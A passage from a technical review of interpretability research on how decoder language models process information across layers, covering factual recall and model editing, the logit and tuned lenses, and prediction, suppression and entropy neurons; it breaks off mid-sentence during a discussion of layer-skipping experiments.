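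The statement works better as a rough description of what the first layer contributes to joining. In Llama 2 7B, swapping the outputs of the first layer's components between splits with the same last piece had no effect, so information from the earlier piece only began to matter in the second layer. But removing the first layer's MLP output at the last piece damaged the word's representation about as much as removing the second layer's. The first layer seems to prepare each piece before the model joins them.

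## Feature building in the middle layers and the forming of a prediction

A vector that identifies the word "bank" does not specify which kind of bank the text is about. In the stage account, the layers after detokenization add this sort of information. During this feature building stage, it is claimed, abstract properties of the text become easier to read out of the residual stream while the provisional next-token prediction barely improves. Both claims are necessary, because if the prediction improved at the same rate, there would be no reason to separate feature building from the forming of a prediction.

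### Word senses and provisional predictions

To look for the first sign, Lad and colleagues used Word-in-Context (WiC), a dataset of sentence pairs that share a word. The task is to decide whether the word has the same sense in both sentences. For example, "bank" has different senses in "the muddy bank" and "the central bank". In every model family and size, probe accuracy rose gradually, peaked around the middle layers and then fell. The rise fits the claimed stage, but it is too gradual to show where the stage begins.

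For the second sign, they applied the logit lens after every layer and measured the entropy of the provisional prediction and its KL divergence from the final one. Entropy is the weaker evidence, because a provisional prediction can be confident and wrong. The paper's plot supports the claim, since it shows the divergence falling only from about mid-depth, and the paper's description of the next stage agrees. One sentence in the 2025 version calls the divergence in the early layers "low", but this is evidently a slip, as it would mean that the prediction was almost finished there, the opposite of what the stage requires.

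Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, looked for the first sign in newer models, mainly Qwen3. They wrote four-word sequences that follow a pattern such as ABBA, using two vocabularies with no words in common ("cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil"). They trained classifiers to identify the pattern in one vocabulary and tested them on the other. The classifiers received only what a layer adds to the stream, $h_{l+1} - h_l$, so a pattern that entered at layer 5 would not automatically count for layer 20. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, where probes for the identity of the visible word did worse. This is better evidence than the WiC curve about what the middle layers contribute, although a layer could be repeating something the stream already contained.

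Zhang and colleagues also removed attention heads from Gemma 3 12B. Removing the heads that scored highest on a measure of combining information lowered reasoning accuracy more than removing random heads did. The measure uses only the sizes of the heads' outputs over time, so the experiment doesn't show that these heads build the abstract patterns.

### How a decoder recalls a fact

Researchers have worked out factual recall in more detail than any other example of feature building. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times:

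1. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researchers save all its vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle".
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but overwrite one vector, at one position and layer, with its saved value. The remaining layers then run as usual.

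The effect of that vector is the probability it brings back:

$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the vector at the subject's last token after layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6.

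A restored vector might only carry information that later layers still have to process. Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the MLP outputs for the subject's last token fixed at their corrupted values. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then lost its effect, but restoring them higher up worked nearly as well as before. The MLPs in between must therefore contribute something that the low-layer vectors lack. They propose that these middle MLPs take in a vector that identifies the subject and add the subject's properties to it, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjecture that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact equally well.

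*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps by which the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. The study used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, all of which the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple).

First, the MLPs enrich the vector at the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to this vector, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens and measured what share of them appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share rises through the layers to almost 50%, compared with 4.1% for the average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs at that position cut the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

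Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last position of the prompt. The subject's properties arrive there later. Geva and colleagues found this order by blocking attention from the last position in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45% at the most sensitive depth. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, but at a greater depth, in the middle and upper layers.

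Finally, attention heads in the upper layers extract the answer from the enriched subject. For 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2, at least one attention layer's addition to the last position had the eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLPs. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention does more than copy the subject's most prominent property. Some heads appear to store facts themselves, since a head's weights alone linked the subject to the answer in 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J.

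Both studies find that MLPs add the properties at the subject's last token, but Geva and colleagues find that this starts in lower layers than Meng and colleagues emphasized. Geva and colleagues measure enrichment by reading vectors through the unembedding, which they acknowledge is only approximate in early layers. Part of the measured rise could therefore come from vectors becoming easier to read. The results from blocking attention do not have this problem.

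Factual recall fits the stage account if enrichment counts as feature building and extraction as the forming of a prediction. But the two happen at different positions, and enrichment continues into late layers. At layer 40 of 48, the top tokens for "Roman Republic" include "Augustus" and "Caesar", which are properties of the subject and unlikely next words. A single border at mid-depth can only be an average over positions that move between stages at very different layers. Lad and colleagues accept this and cite factual recall as a process with its own timing.

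### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues also tested their hypothesis by changing a model's weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the output matrix $W$ of one MLP as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key $k_*$ is the pattern of neuron activations at the subject's last token. The value $v_*$ is an MLP output that makes the model give a new answer, such as Paris for the Space Needle. The edited matrix is

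$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying the edited matrix by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text and keeps the edit from disturbing other stored values. On a question-answering benchmark, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 99.8% of the time after editing, compared with 22.2% before. Fine-tuning a single layer did almost as well, at 99.6%.

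A successful edit at a traced layer supports the tracing only if edits at other layers work less well. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit there, measured as the share of the possible gain in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

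ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But this ceiling can't account for the whole result. They repeated the comparison with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

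Hase and colleagues do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Tracing finds where a normal run carries the information, whereas editing finds where a change can override it. Because the residual stream is a sum, a large enough addition at one layer can outweigh the contributions of several others. They hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", which resembles the conjecture of Meng and colleagues. Hase and colleagues found this puzzling because rearranging a transformer's layers can do great damage. But Lad and colleagues later found that swapping two neighbouring middle layers does little harm, which makes it less surprising that a fact can enter the stream at several depths.

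This weakens one argument for the feature building stage. Lad and colleagues cite model-editing research as evidence that MLPs in the early to middle layers are important for factual recall, but edits succeed at nearly every layer, so their success can't show which layers matter for recall. This doesn't affect the evidence from tracing and from blocking attention.

Editing methods guided by causal tracing often change similar but unrelated facts, according to *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), which selects individual neurons instead. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that most editing research concerns facts with a subject, a relation and an object. The layers that matter for such facts may not matter in the same way for other kinds of learning.

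### Correcting the logit lens

The claim that predictions barely improve during feature building depends on the logit lens, which is least reliable in the early layers. The lens replaces everything the later layers add with zero, so it leaves out a constant if those additions don't average to zero. Suppose the later layers of a model add 3 to the logit of "the" on every text. If the lens gives "the" a logit of 1 and "zebra" a logit of 2 at layer 5, it ranks "zebra" first, although adding the constant would put "the" ahead by 4 to 2.

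The form of the vectors also changes with depth. Belrose and colleagues found that in Pythia 12B, two dimensions with very high variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics of the residual stream from then on. Even without these two dimensions, the vectors of two layers differ more the further apart the layers are. An unembedding trained on the last layer's vectors may therefore decode layer 5's vectors incorrectly.

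The affine map that the tuned lens learns for each layer corrects both problems:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

The offset $b_l$ can supply the missing constant, and the matrix $A_l$ can undo the change of form. Belrose and colleagues kept the model frozen and trained each map to minimize the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. Because the target was the model's own output and not the true next word, training did not reward the lens for learning more than the model did. They also tested whether the lens relies on directions that influence the model's output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they removed one direction at a time, and the effect on the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the effect on the model's output.

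With the tuned lens, the prediction tends to approach the final one smoothly, and each layer improves on the one before. The flat stretch in the first half of the model is therefore largely specific to the logit lens. The early layers make progress towards a prediction, but in a form that the unembedding can't use directly. The change at mid-depth may be a change in this form. Lad and colleagues describe it similarly in the first version of their paper, as vectors aligning with the vocabulary, and attribute it partly to prediction neurons, which raise the scores of particular tokens. Other studies have found that the layers' contributions to the stream change at about the same depth.

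### Guess-then-refine

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to develop a rival account called "guess-then-refine". In this account, a decoder has a provisional prediction from the first layer, which starts as a guess based on how common tokens are. Later layers revise it as information about the context accumulates.

They gave GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B passages from Wikipedia, cut off at random points, and recorded the lens's top token at every layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer but only about a third of the final ones. About 80% of those first-layer predictions had changed by the last layer. When the first layer's top token was outside the 1,000 most frequent, it changed almost every time.

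Gupta and colleagues also recorded the layer at which the model's eventual choice first reached the top rank. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, this happened around layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the", and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. In three-token answers to factual questions, such as "New York City", the first token reached the top rank around layer 27 in Pythia-6.9B, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. "City" is easy to predict once "New York" is in the text.

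They conclude that models use more layers for harder predictions. Other measurements with the tuned lens show a similar but weaker relation. For questions from eleven tasks, Belrose and colleagues measured the layer at which Pythia 12B's answer stopped changing and how late in training the model had settled on that answer. The correlations between the two ranged from 0.16 to 0.66. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) tested whether five models settle on wrong answers at later layers than right ones. Of the correlations it reports, 97% were positive, but 80% were below 0.3.

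### Whether the early guesses come from the model or the lens

No decoder outputs a token at layer 1, so the early guesses exist only as lens readings. The logit lens gives the opposite result from the tuned lens: tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent dominate the early layers. Gupta and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the logit lens's failure to decode those layers. But the tuned lens could itself be the source of the frequent tokens. If a vector contained no information about the next token, the best a trained lens could do would be to output the model's average prediction every time, and the offset $b_l$ could supply most of that.

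The researchers made three arguments against such a bias. The first is that the tuned lens gives each token about the same average probability in early layers as the model does at the end, so it does not inflate the frequent ones. But training pushes the lens towards matching those averages regardless of what the vectors contain. Suppose a model is certain of "the" on 30% of texts and of each of 70 other tokens on 1% of texts. A lens that gets no information from the vectors does best by always giving "the" a probability of 30% and each of the others 1%. Its average probabilities then match the model's exactly, but "the" is its top token on every text.

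They also argue that a bias from training should affect every layer, because all the maps have the same training objective, but frequent tokens dominate only the early layers. This argument is also inconclusive, because the vectors of later layers contain more information about the next token, and a lens trained on them therefore relies less on averages.

For the third check, Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the contribution of "the" to the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000, so that it counted about as much as a much rarer token. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers. This is the best of the three arguments, because it rules out the simplest version of the bias, in which the lens predicts "the" too often only because the word is so common in training. However, they reduced the contribution of only one token. The lens could still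 have learned a general bias towards frequent tokens from the others, and this might have raised the ranking of "the".

The checks therefore support the narrower claim that an affine map can extract little about the next token from the early layers beyond overall token frequencies. They don't show that the model represents "the" as a candidate and later rejects it. Belrose and colleagues also found that when they changed the stream in Pythia 160M, the effects on the tuned lens and on the model's output matched less closely in early layers than in late ones. So the lens is a less reliable guide to the model in the early layers, where these guesses appear.

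The same problem affects the result for function words. If the lens defaults to frequent tokens, "the" will reach the top rank early whenever it is also the final answer, even if the model has not started to predict it. Gupta and colleagues also report that an intermediate layer's top token matches the final one more often for function words, but they used the tuned lens there too. The token order within "New York City" is harder to explain this way, because a general bias towards frequent tokens would not rank the last token of a name above the first.

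In one experiment that does not use a lens, they gave the models sentiment questions, to be answered with "positive" or "negative", and multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, to be answered with a letter from A to D. They then took the vector at the answer position of a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed a multiple-choice question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with one of the letters when they inserted the vector in the early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it beyond a transition near the middle. The other models behaved similarly.

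Gupta and colleagues interpret this as two phases, in which the model first gathers the valid options and then chooses among them. The patching shows when the answer position becomes committed to one set of options. Before that point, the later layers can still collect the letters from the multiple-choice prompt, whatever the inserted vector contained, so the early result doesn't show that the model had already made a guess there. The evidence for the choice among the options again comes from the tuned lens. In three of the four models, the lens places the transition at about the same depth as the patching. In Llama 3 8B, the lens places the transition too late, partly because it ranks "neutral", which is not one of the options, among the top answers to the sentiment questions.

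## How the last layers adjust the output

In the last layers of a decoder, the provisional prediction is much closer to the final one than at mid-depth, yet the MLPs in these layers make the largest additions to the residual stream. Under the stage account, these additions sharpen the output by removing features the model no longer needs. Most of the evidence comes from the output weights of single neurons. Only the final normalization and the unembedding come after a neuron in the last layer, so its output weights show fairly directly which tokens' scores it changes.

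### Neuron types in the output weights

Multiplying a neuron's output vector $w$ by the unembedding gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. Apart from the final normalization, this is the amount that the neuron adds to that token's logit per unit of activation. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neurons by the cosine similarity between $w$ and each token's unembedding vector $u_t$:

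$$c_t = \frac{w \cdot u_t}{\|w\|\,\|u_t\|}$$

They then classified neurons by the shape of the distribution of these $N$ values, which have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \left(\frac{c_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \left(\frac{c_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

Kurtosis is high when a few values lie very far from the rest, and the sign of the skew shows on which side they lie. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

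An invented example has three neurons and a vocabulary of 100 tokens. The first neuron has a value of 1 for one token and 0 for all the others, which gives a skew of about 9.8 and a kurtosis of 98. The second has −1 in place of the 1, so its skew is about −9.8 and its kurtosis is again 98. The third has 1 for half of the tokens and −1 for the other half. Its skew is 0 and its kurtosis only 1, but its variance is 1, compared with about 0.01 for the other two.

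Gurnee and colleagues describe extreme examples of prediction neurons, suppression neurons and what they call partition neurons. In GPT-2 Medium, one prediction neuron raises the scores of the numbers from 1700 to 2050, most of which are probably years, and one suppression neuron lowers the scores of tokens containing an opening parenthesis. One partition neuron raises the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the scores of those that don't, which amounts to predicting whether a new word will start.

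Two further types change the model's confidence:

| Type | Effect on the logits | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction neuron | Raises a small set of tokens | High kurtosis, positive skew |
| Suppression neuron | Lowers a small set of tokens | High kurtosis, negative skew |
| Partition neuron | Raises one part of the vocabulary and lowers the rest | High variance |
| Entropy neuron | Shrinks or enlarges all logits together | Very low variance, usually with large output weights |
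| Token-frequency neuron | Shifts each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency | An ablation test, described below |

### Where prediction and suppression neurons occur

Gurnee and colleagues applied these statistics to five copies of GPT-2 Medium that differ only in their random starting weights. Prediction neurons became increasingly common from about the middle of each model, but suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them at the end. Five Pythia models, which use separate matrices for embedding and unembedding, showed largely the same pattern. This suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on GPT-2's use of a single matrix for both.

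Using the same method, Lad and colleagues found that prediction neurons are most common at about 85% of a model's depth and that suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers. Prediction neurons become rarer after about 90% of the depth, but the provisional prediction keeps approaching the final one, in some Pythia models even faster than before. Some other mechanism must therefore contribute at the end, and Lad and colleagues suggest that it is suppression neurons.

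The Phi models have by far the highest density of prediction and suppression neurons, at nearly 15% and 25% per layer, respectively. These densities are five to eight times those in GPT-2 and three to seven times those in Pythia. Phi models also perform unusually well for their size, but their training data differs from that of the other families too, so the comparison can't show that having more of these neurons makes a model better.

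Counting neurons by their weights does not measure what they do. A neuron that is active on every token counts the same as one that is active on one token in a million, and the totals depend on the kurtosis threshold the researchers choose. The sign of the weights is also less informative in newer models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, activations never fall far below zero, so a neuron whose weights lower the scores of year tokens can barely raise them. Llama and Qwen models use a gated activation that can be strongly negative, and when it is, a "suppression neuron" raises the scores it would otherwise lower. Without data on activations, the counts for these models are weak evidence of how much suppression takes place.

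Gurnee and colleagues examined activations in GPT-2 and found, surprisingly, that suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the scores for years tends to be active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons respond when a year is plausible but uncertain. Several prediction and suppression neurons, each with its own errors, could then combine to give a better estimate of how likely a year is. This finding fits poorly with one role that Lad and colleagues propose for suppression neurons, lowering the probability of invalid tokens, because the suppressed tokens are often correct.

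To test whether neurons work together this way, Lad and colleagues trained linear probes on 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "ing". Probes on single suppression neurons did about as well as the model itself, and probes on groups of prediction neurons sometimes did better. But the probes only had to answer one yes-or-no question, while the model has to choose among 50,257 tokens. Groups would also beat single neurons whenever the neurons carry partly different information, whether or not the model adds up their contributions as votes.

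Neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens also occur in earlier layers. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) examined OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In the first half of the largest model, they found 5,351 neurons that each respond to only one to five tokens, usually variants of the same word. More than 80% of these neurons have output vectors that point away from the tokens that trigger them. One neuron, for example, responds to "weather" by raising the scores of "patterns" and "conditions" as possible next words and lowering the score of "weather" itself.

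Voita and colleagues conclude that the model actively removes the current token's identity, rather than just losing it among later additions. They inferred this from the direction of the weights and did not test it by disabling the neurons. The removed information is also about the input token, whereas late suppression neurons act on candidates for the next token. Still, the finding means that erasing information from the stream is not enough to identify a last stage.

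### A head that lowers repeated words

Attention heads can suppress tokens too. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied L10H7, a head in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 Small. Its main function takes three steps, for instance after "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier components predict "love", a word that already appears in the text.
2. At the position of "and", the head attends back to "love".
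3. The head lowers the score of "love", which makes other continuations, such as "war", more probable.

The head's weights fit this description for most of the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, a prediction of the token leads the head to attend most strongly to that same token. For 84.70%, attending to a token puts it among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowers most. To check the description on ordinary web text, the researchers removed everything the head does except copy suppression and compared the damage with that from removing its whole direct effect:

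$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{head removed}}}$$

Each $D$ is the average KL divergence from the model's original predictions. The result was 76.9%. McDougall and colleagues do not explain when or how strongly the head activates, but few studies account for so much of a component's behavior on ordinary text.

Copy suppression also helps address the concern that provisional predictions might exist only as readings of a lens. L10H7 responds to what earlier layers predict, so the model itself uses the prediction by this depth. However, the head does not seem to rely only on the directions that the logit lens reads, because the researchers reproduced less of its effect when they limited part of its input to the unembedding vectors of tokens.

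L10H7 also accounts for some self-repair. When the task is to complete a sentence with one of two names, disabling the heads that copy the name leaves L10H7 and a similar head in the last layer with less to suppress. These two heads provide 39% of the later attention heads' compensation for the disabled heads.

### Large weights with almost no direct effect

Gurnee and colleagues found entropy neurons while looking at neurons with unusually large weights. Training penalizes large weights, so they should persist only if they are useful. Yet one neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium had the 15th-largest weights in the model and the lowest variance in its effect on the logits. This neuron appeared to do almost nothing, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change any probability.

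Fixing one neuron's activation at higher values sharply increased the scale of the final normalization and made the predictions less certain, but hardly changed the rank of the correct next token. Twenty randomly chosen neurons from the last two layers had no comparable effect.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how this happens using singular value decomposition, which splits the stream into perpendicular directions and shows how strongly the unembedding responds to each. In GPT-2 Small, the response is close to zero for about the last dozen of the 768 directions. These directions form an effective null space, which has almost no direct influence on the logits. The six entropy neurons that the researchers selected write almost entirely into this space.

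The mechanism has four steps:

1. The neuron adds a long vector $z$ that lies in the null space.
2. The unembedding hardly responds to $z$, so $(h+z)W_U \approx hW_U$.
3. The stream is now longer, so the final normalization divides it by a larger number.
4. All the logits shrink by the same factor, and the probabilities move closer together.

If $z$ is perpendicular to $h$ and we leave out constants, the logits are

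$$\frac{(h+z)W_U}{\|h+z\|} \approx \frac{hW_U}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2+\|z\|^2}}$$

Suppose a model's vocabulary has three tokens, with logits of 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the entropy is 0.44 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Halving the logits to 2, 1 and 0 gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and an entropy of 0.83 nats. The tokens keep the same order, but the model is much less confident.

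To halve the logits, the neuron has to double the length of the stream. That requires $\sqrt{\|h\|^2+\|z\|^2} = 2\|h\|$, or $\|z\| = \sqrt{3}\,\|h\|$, so the neuron's addition $z$ must be about 1.73 times as long as the rest of the stream, $h$. If it were only half as long as the rest, the logits would shrink by about 11%. This is why such a neuron benefits from large output weights. In GPT-2, the normalization also adds a learned offset after the division, which the rescaling doesn't affect, so two tokens with nearly equal logits can still change order.

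The mechanism may also explain why Gurnee and colleagues found that a higher activation of the entropy neuron sometimes made the model more confident. For example, if the stream has a component of −2 along the neuron's direction, adding 1 leaves −1, so the stream gets shorter and the logits grow. Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron in the second-to-last layer whose output vector points in nearly the opposite direction (a cosine similarity of −0.886). Raising its activation lowered the average entropy.

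### Testing the role of normalization

To measure how much of a neuron's influence passes through the normalization, Stolfo and colleagues replaced its activation with its average and recorded the mean absolute change in the model's loss. This is the total effect (TE). They then repeated the replacement while keeping the scale of the final normalization at its original value, which gives the direct effect (DE). The share that passes through the normalization is

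$$1 - \frac{\text{DE}}{\text{TE}}$$

If the loss changes by 0.010 in the first test and 0.002 in the second, the share is 80%. In GPT-2 Small, the total and direct effects were about equal for 100 random neurons in the last layer. For the six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, and in some cases only a small fraction of it.

Neurons of this kind also exist in larger models, but the share of their effect that depends on rescaling varies. It is about 80% in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. Training with dropout may contribute to the difference. Of two versions of Pythia 160M, the one trained with dropout had a more pronounced null space.

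If entropy neurons work through normalization, they should stop working in a model without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on all four sizes of GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). They replaced the changing scale with a constant, one normalization step at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement. The entropy neurons became inactive, as expected.

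Removing normalization from GPT-2 raised its average loss by only 0.03 to 0.10 on a filtered version of the Pile, so the model can predict text almost as well without this mechanism. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without normalization had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, but its median loss was 1.09, compared with 1.01. Baroni and colleagues attribute the high average to extreme overconfidence on very few texts. Because they removed normalization throughout the model, entropy neurons may account for only part of these changes.

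### Confidence in repeated text

Fixing a neuron's activation shows what the neuron can do, but not when the model uses it. Stolfo and colleagues therefore studied induction, in which a model continues a sequence that has appeared before. They gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of web text and then repeated them. During the repetition, the model became much more accurate and more confident, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed considerably.

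One of them, neuron 2378 in the last layer, limits this confidence. When the researchers stopped its activation from rising above its average on the first 100 tokens, entropy fell by up to 70% during the repetition and by up to 20% in natural texts with repeated six-token sequences. The neuron slightly increases the loss where the model is right, but prevents very large losses where the model is confidently wrong. In one text, the model predicts "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduces the loss from this mistake.

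The researchers also traced what activates the neuron. They disabled an induction head in the sixth layer by forcing it to attend only to the first token of the text, and the neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average output during repetitions, the activation was about 8. The average contains little information about any particular token, so the neuron seems to respond mainly to a general signal that the text is repeating itself. The head has little direct influence on the neuron, so the signal probably passes through other components first.

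Repeated text can also contradict what a model learned in training. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, used prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". An answer of "Italy" copies the context, while "France" comes from stored knowledge. In five models, they replaced each entropy neuron's activation with its average and concluded that these neurons inhibit copying. The table shows the percentage of answers that switched to the one in the context, with the average for 100 random sets of neurons in brackets.

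| Model | Answers that came from stored knowledge | Answers that had matched neither source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0 (1.2) | 3.3 (0.4) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.0 (0.3) | 2.0 (0.7) |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4 (0.2) | 2.5 (0.3) |
| Mistral 7B | 2.2 (0.6) | 0.0 (0.3) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5 (0.9) | 6.2 (0.2) |

In four of the models, removing the entropy neurons mainly affected answers that had matched neither the context nor stored knowledge. Only Mistral's answers switched clearly more often from stored knowledge to the context, and in three models removing random neurons caused more of these switches than removing entropy neurons did. Only 0.1–1.0% of answers changed category overall. These results are weak evidence that entropy neurons determine whether a model uses the context or its stored knowledge.

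We would expect a small effect because the models always gave their top-ranked token, which rescaling alone does not change. Any changed answers must come from the neurons' remaining direct effects or from near ties. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the replacement value. In Llama 3 8B, using the average changed 0.5% of answers, while a value up to three standard deviations higher changed 99.5%. Such a large change probably reflects an unusual state of the stream more than the neurons' normal function.

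The study also shows that large weights are not a reliable sign of entropy neurons in newer models. In Llama 3 8B, the neurons that write mostly into the null space have smaller output weights than other neurons. Tighidet and colleagues therefore selected neurons only by their low variance and by how much of their output goes into the null space.

### Neurons that follow word frequency

A model can also become less confident by moving its prediction towards the overall frequencies of tokens. In Pythia 410M, Stolfo and colleagues found that the higher the entropy of a prediction, the closer it tends to be to these frequencies. They looked for neurons that control this through a single direction in the logits:

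$$v_t = \log p_t - \frac{1}{N}\sum_s \log p_s$$

Here $p_t$ is the frequency of token $t$ in the training data. Suppose three tokens make up 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the training data, and we ignore all others. Then $v$ is about (2.3, 0, −2.3). If the model's logits are all equal, adding $v$ gives probabilities of 90%, 9% and 0.9%, in the same ratios as the frequencies. Subtracting $v$ instead reverses the order of the probabilities. Unlike the rescaling by entropy neurons, a shift along $v$ can therefore change which token ranks first.

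To find such neurons, the researchers replaced each activation in the last layer with its average, then repeated the replacement while keeping the logits constant along $v$. For a token-frequency neuron, much of the change in loss disappears in the second test. They found these neurons in Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, although in GPT-2 Small the entropy neurons had much more influence on how close predictions came to the token frequencies.

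Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M, for example, moves predictions towards the token frequencies when it is active, even though its weights make common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. Stolfo and colleagues explain this by a bias in the model, which on average predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies, so lowering them brings the prediction closer to the true frequencies. Judging the neuron by its weights alone would give the wrong effect, which is another reason to be careful with counts based on weights.

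### Whether the last layers sharpen

Suppression neurons do not always sharpen the distribution, if "sharpening" means making it more concentrated. The distribution over the three tokens with logits of 4, 2 and 0 has an entropy of 0.44 nats. A neuron that lowers the second token's logit by 2 reduces the entropy to 0.18, because the first token gains probability. A neuron that instead lowers the first token's logit by 2 makes it equal to the second and increases the entropy to 0.89. Both neurons would have equally strong negative weights and would count equally as suppression neurons. Copy suppression often works like the second case, since L10H7 lowers tokens that earlier layers predict strongly.

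Lad and colleagues interpret the flatter distributions in the last layers of some Pythia models as a correction of overconfident predictions. They accept that suppression neurons may remove alternatives to the top token or reduce confidence in it. Entropy neurons can also raise or lower confidence. Of the six that Stolfo and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Small, two flatten the distribution on repeated text, while others make it slightly more concentrated.

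Lad and colleagues also repeated blocks of three or five neighbouring layers and measured the entropy of the output for each starting depth. Unlike counting neurons, this tests what the layers do. If the last layers always sharpened the output, running them twice should make it more concentrated. But a fall in entropy would not prove that sharpening is their normal function, because the second copy receives input unlike any in its training. The output could also become more concentrated on a wrong answer. Accuracy therefore has to be measured too, and for Qwen 2.5 they tested the altered models on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses the most sensible ending for a short passage.

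The stage's newer name, "residual calibration", covers only part of what the last layers do. They still contain prediction neurons, and their suppression neurons can change which token ranks first. The balance between prediction and calibration may also differ between model families. When Lad and colleagues swapped the last two layers, GPT-2 models mostly kept their top predictions, while Pythia models' predictions collapsed. One possible explanation is that GPT-2's last layer mainly adjusts confidence and Pythia's still contributes much of the prediction itself, but nobody has tested this by separating the two effects within the last layer.

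## What skipping layers shows about the second half of a decoder

A decoder layer's output at one position can change the prediction at that position, and it can also affect later positions through attention in higher layers. Lad and colleagues' deletion tests measured both effects together. Csordás and colleagues separated them and found that, in most of the current models they tested, layers in the second half mainly affect the prediction at the same position.

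### Effects on the current token and on future tokens

They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ran it on ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They chose math because earlier studies had found it especially sensitive to missing layers. They then repeated the main tests on the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 and on three Qwen 3 models.

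The test takes two runs. The first is an ordinary run that saves the residual stream $h_l$ at every layer. The second skips layer $s$ and lets the remaining layers process the altered stream $\bar h_l$. For each later layer $l > s$, the researchers compared what the layer adds in the two runs:

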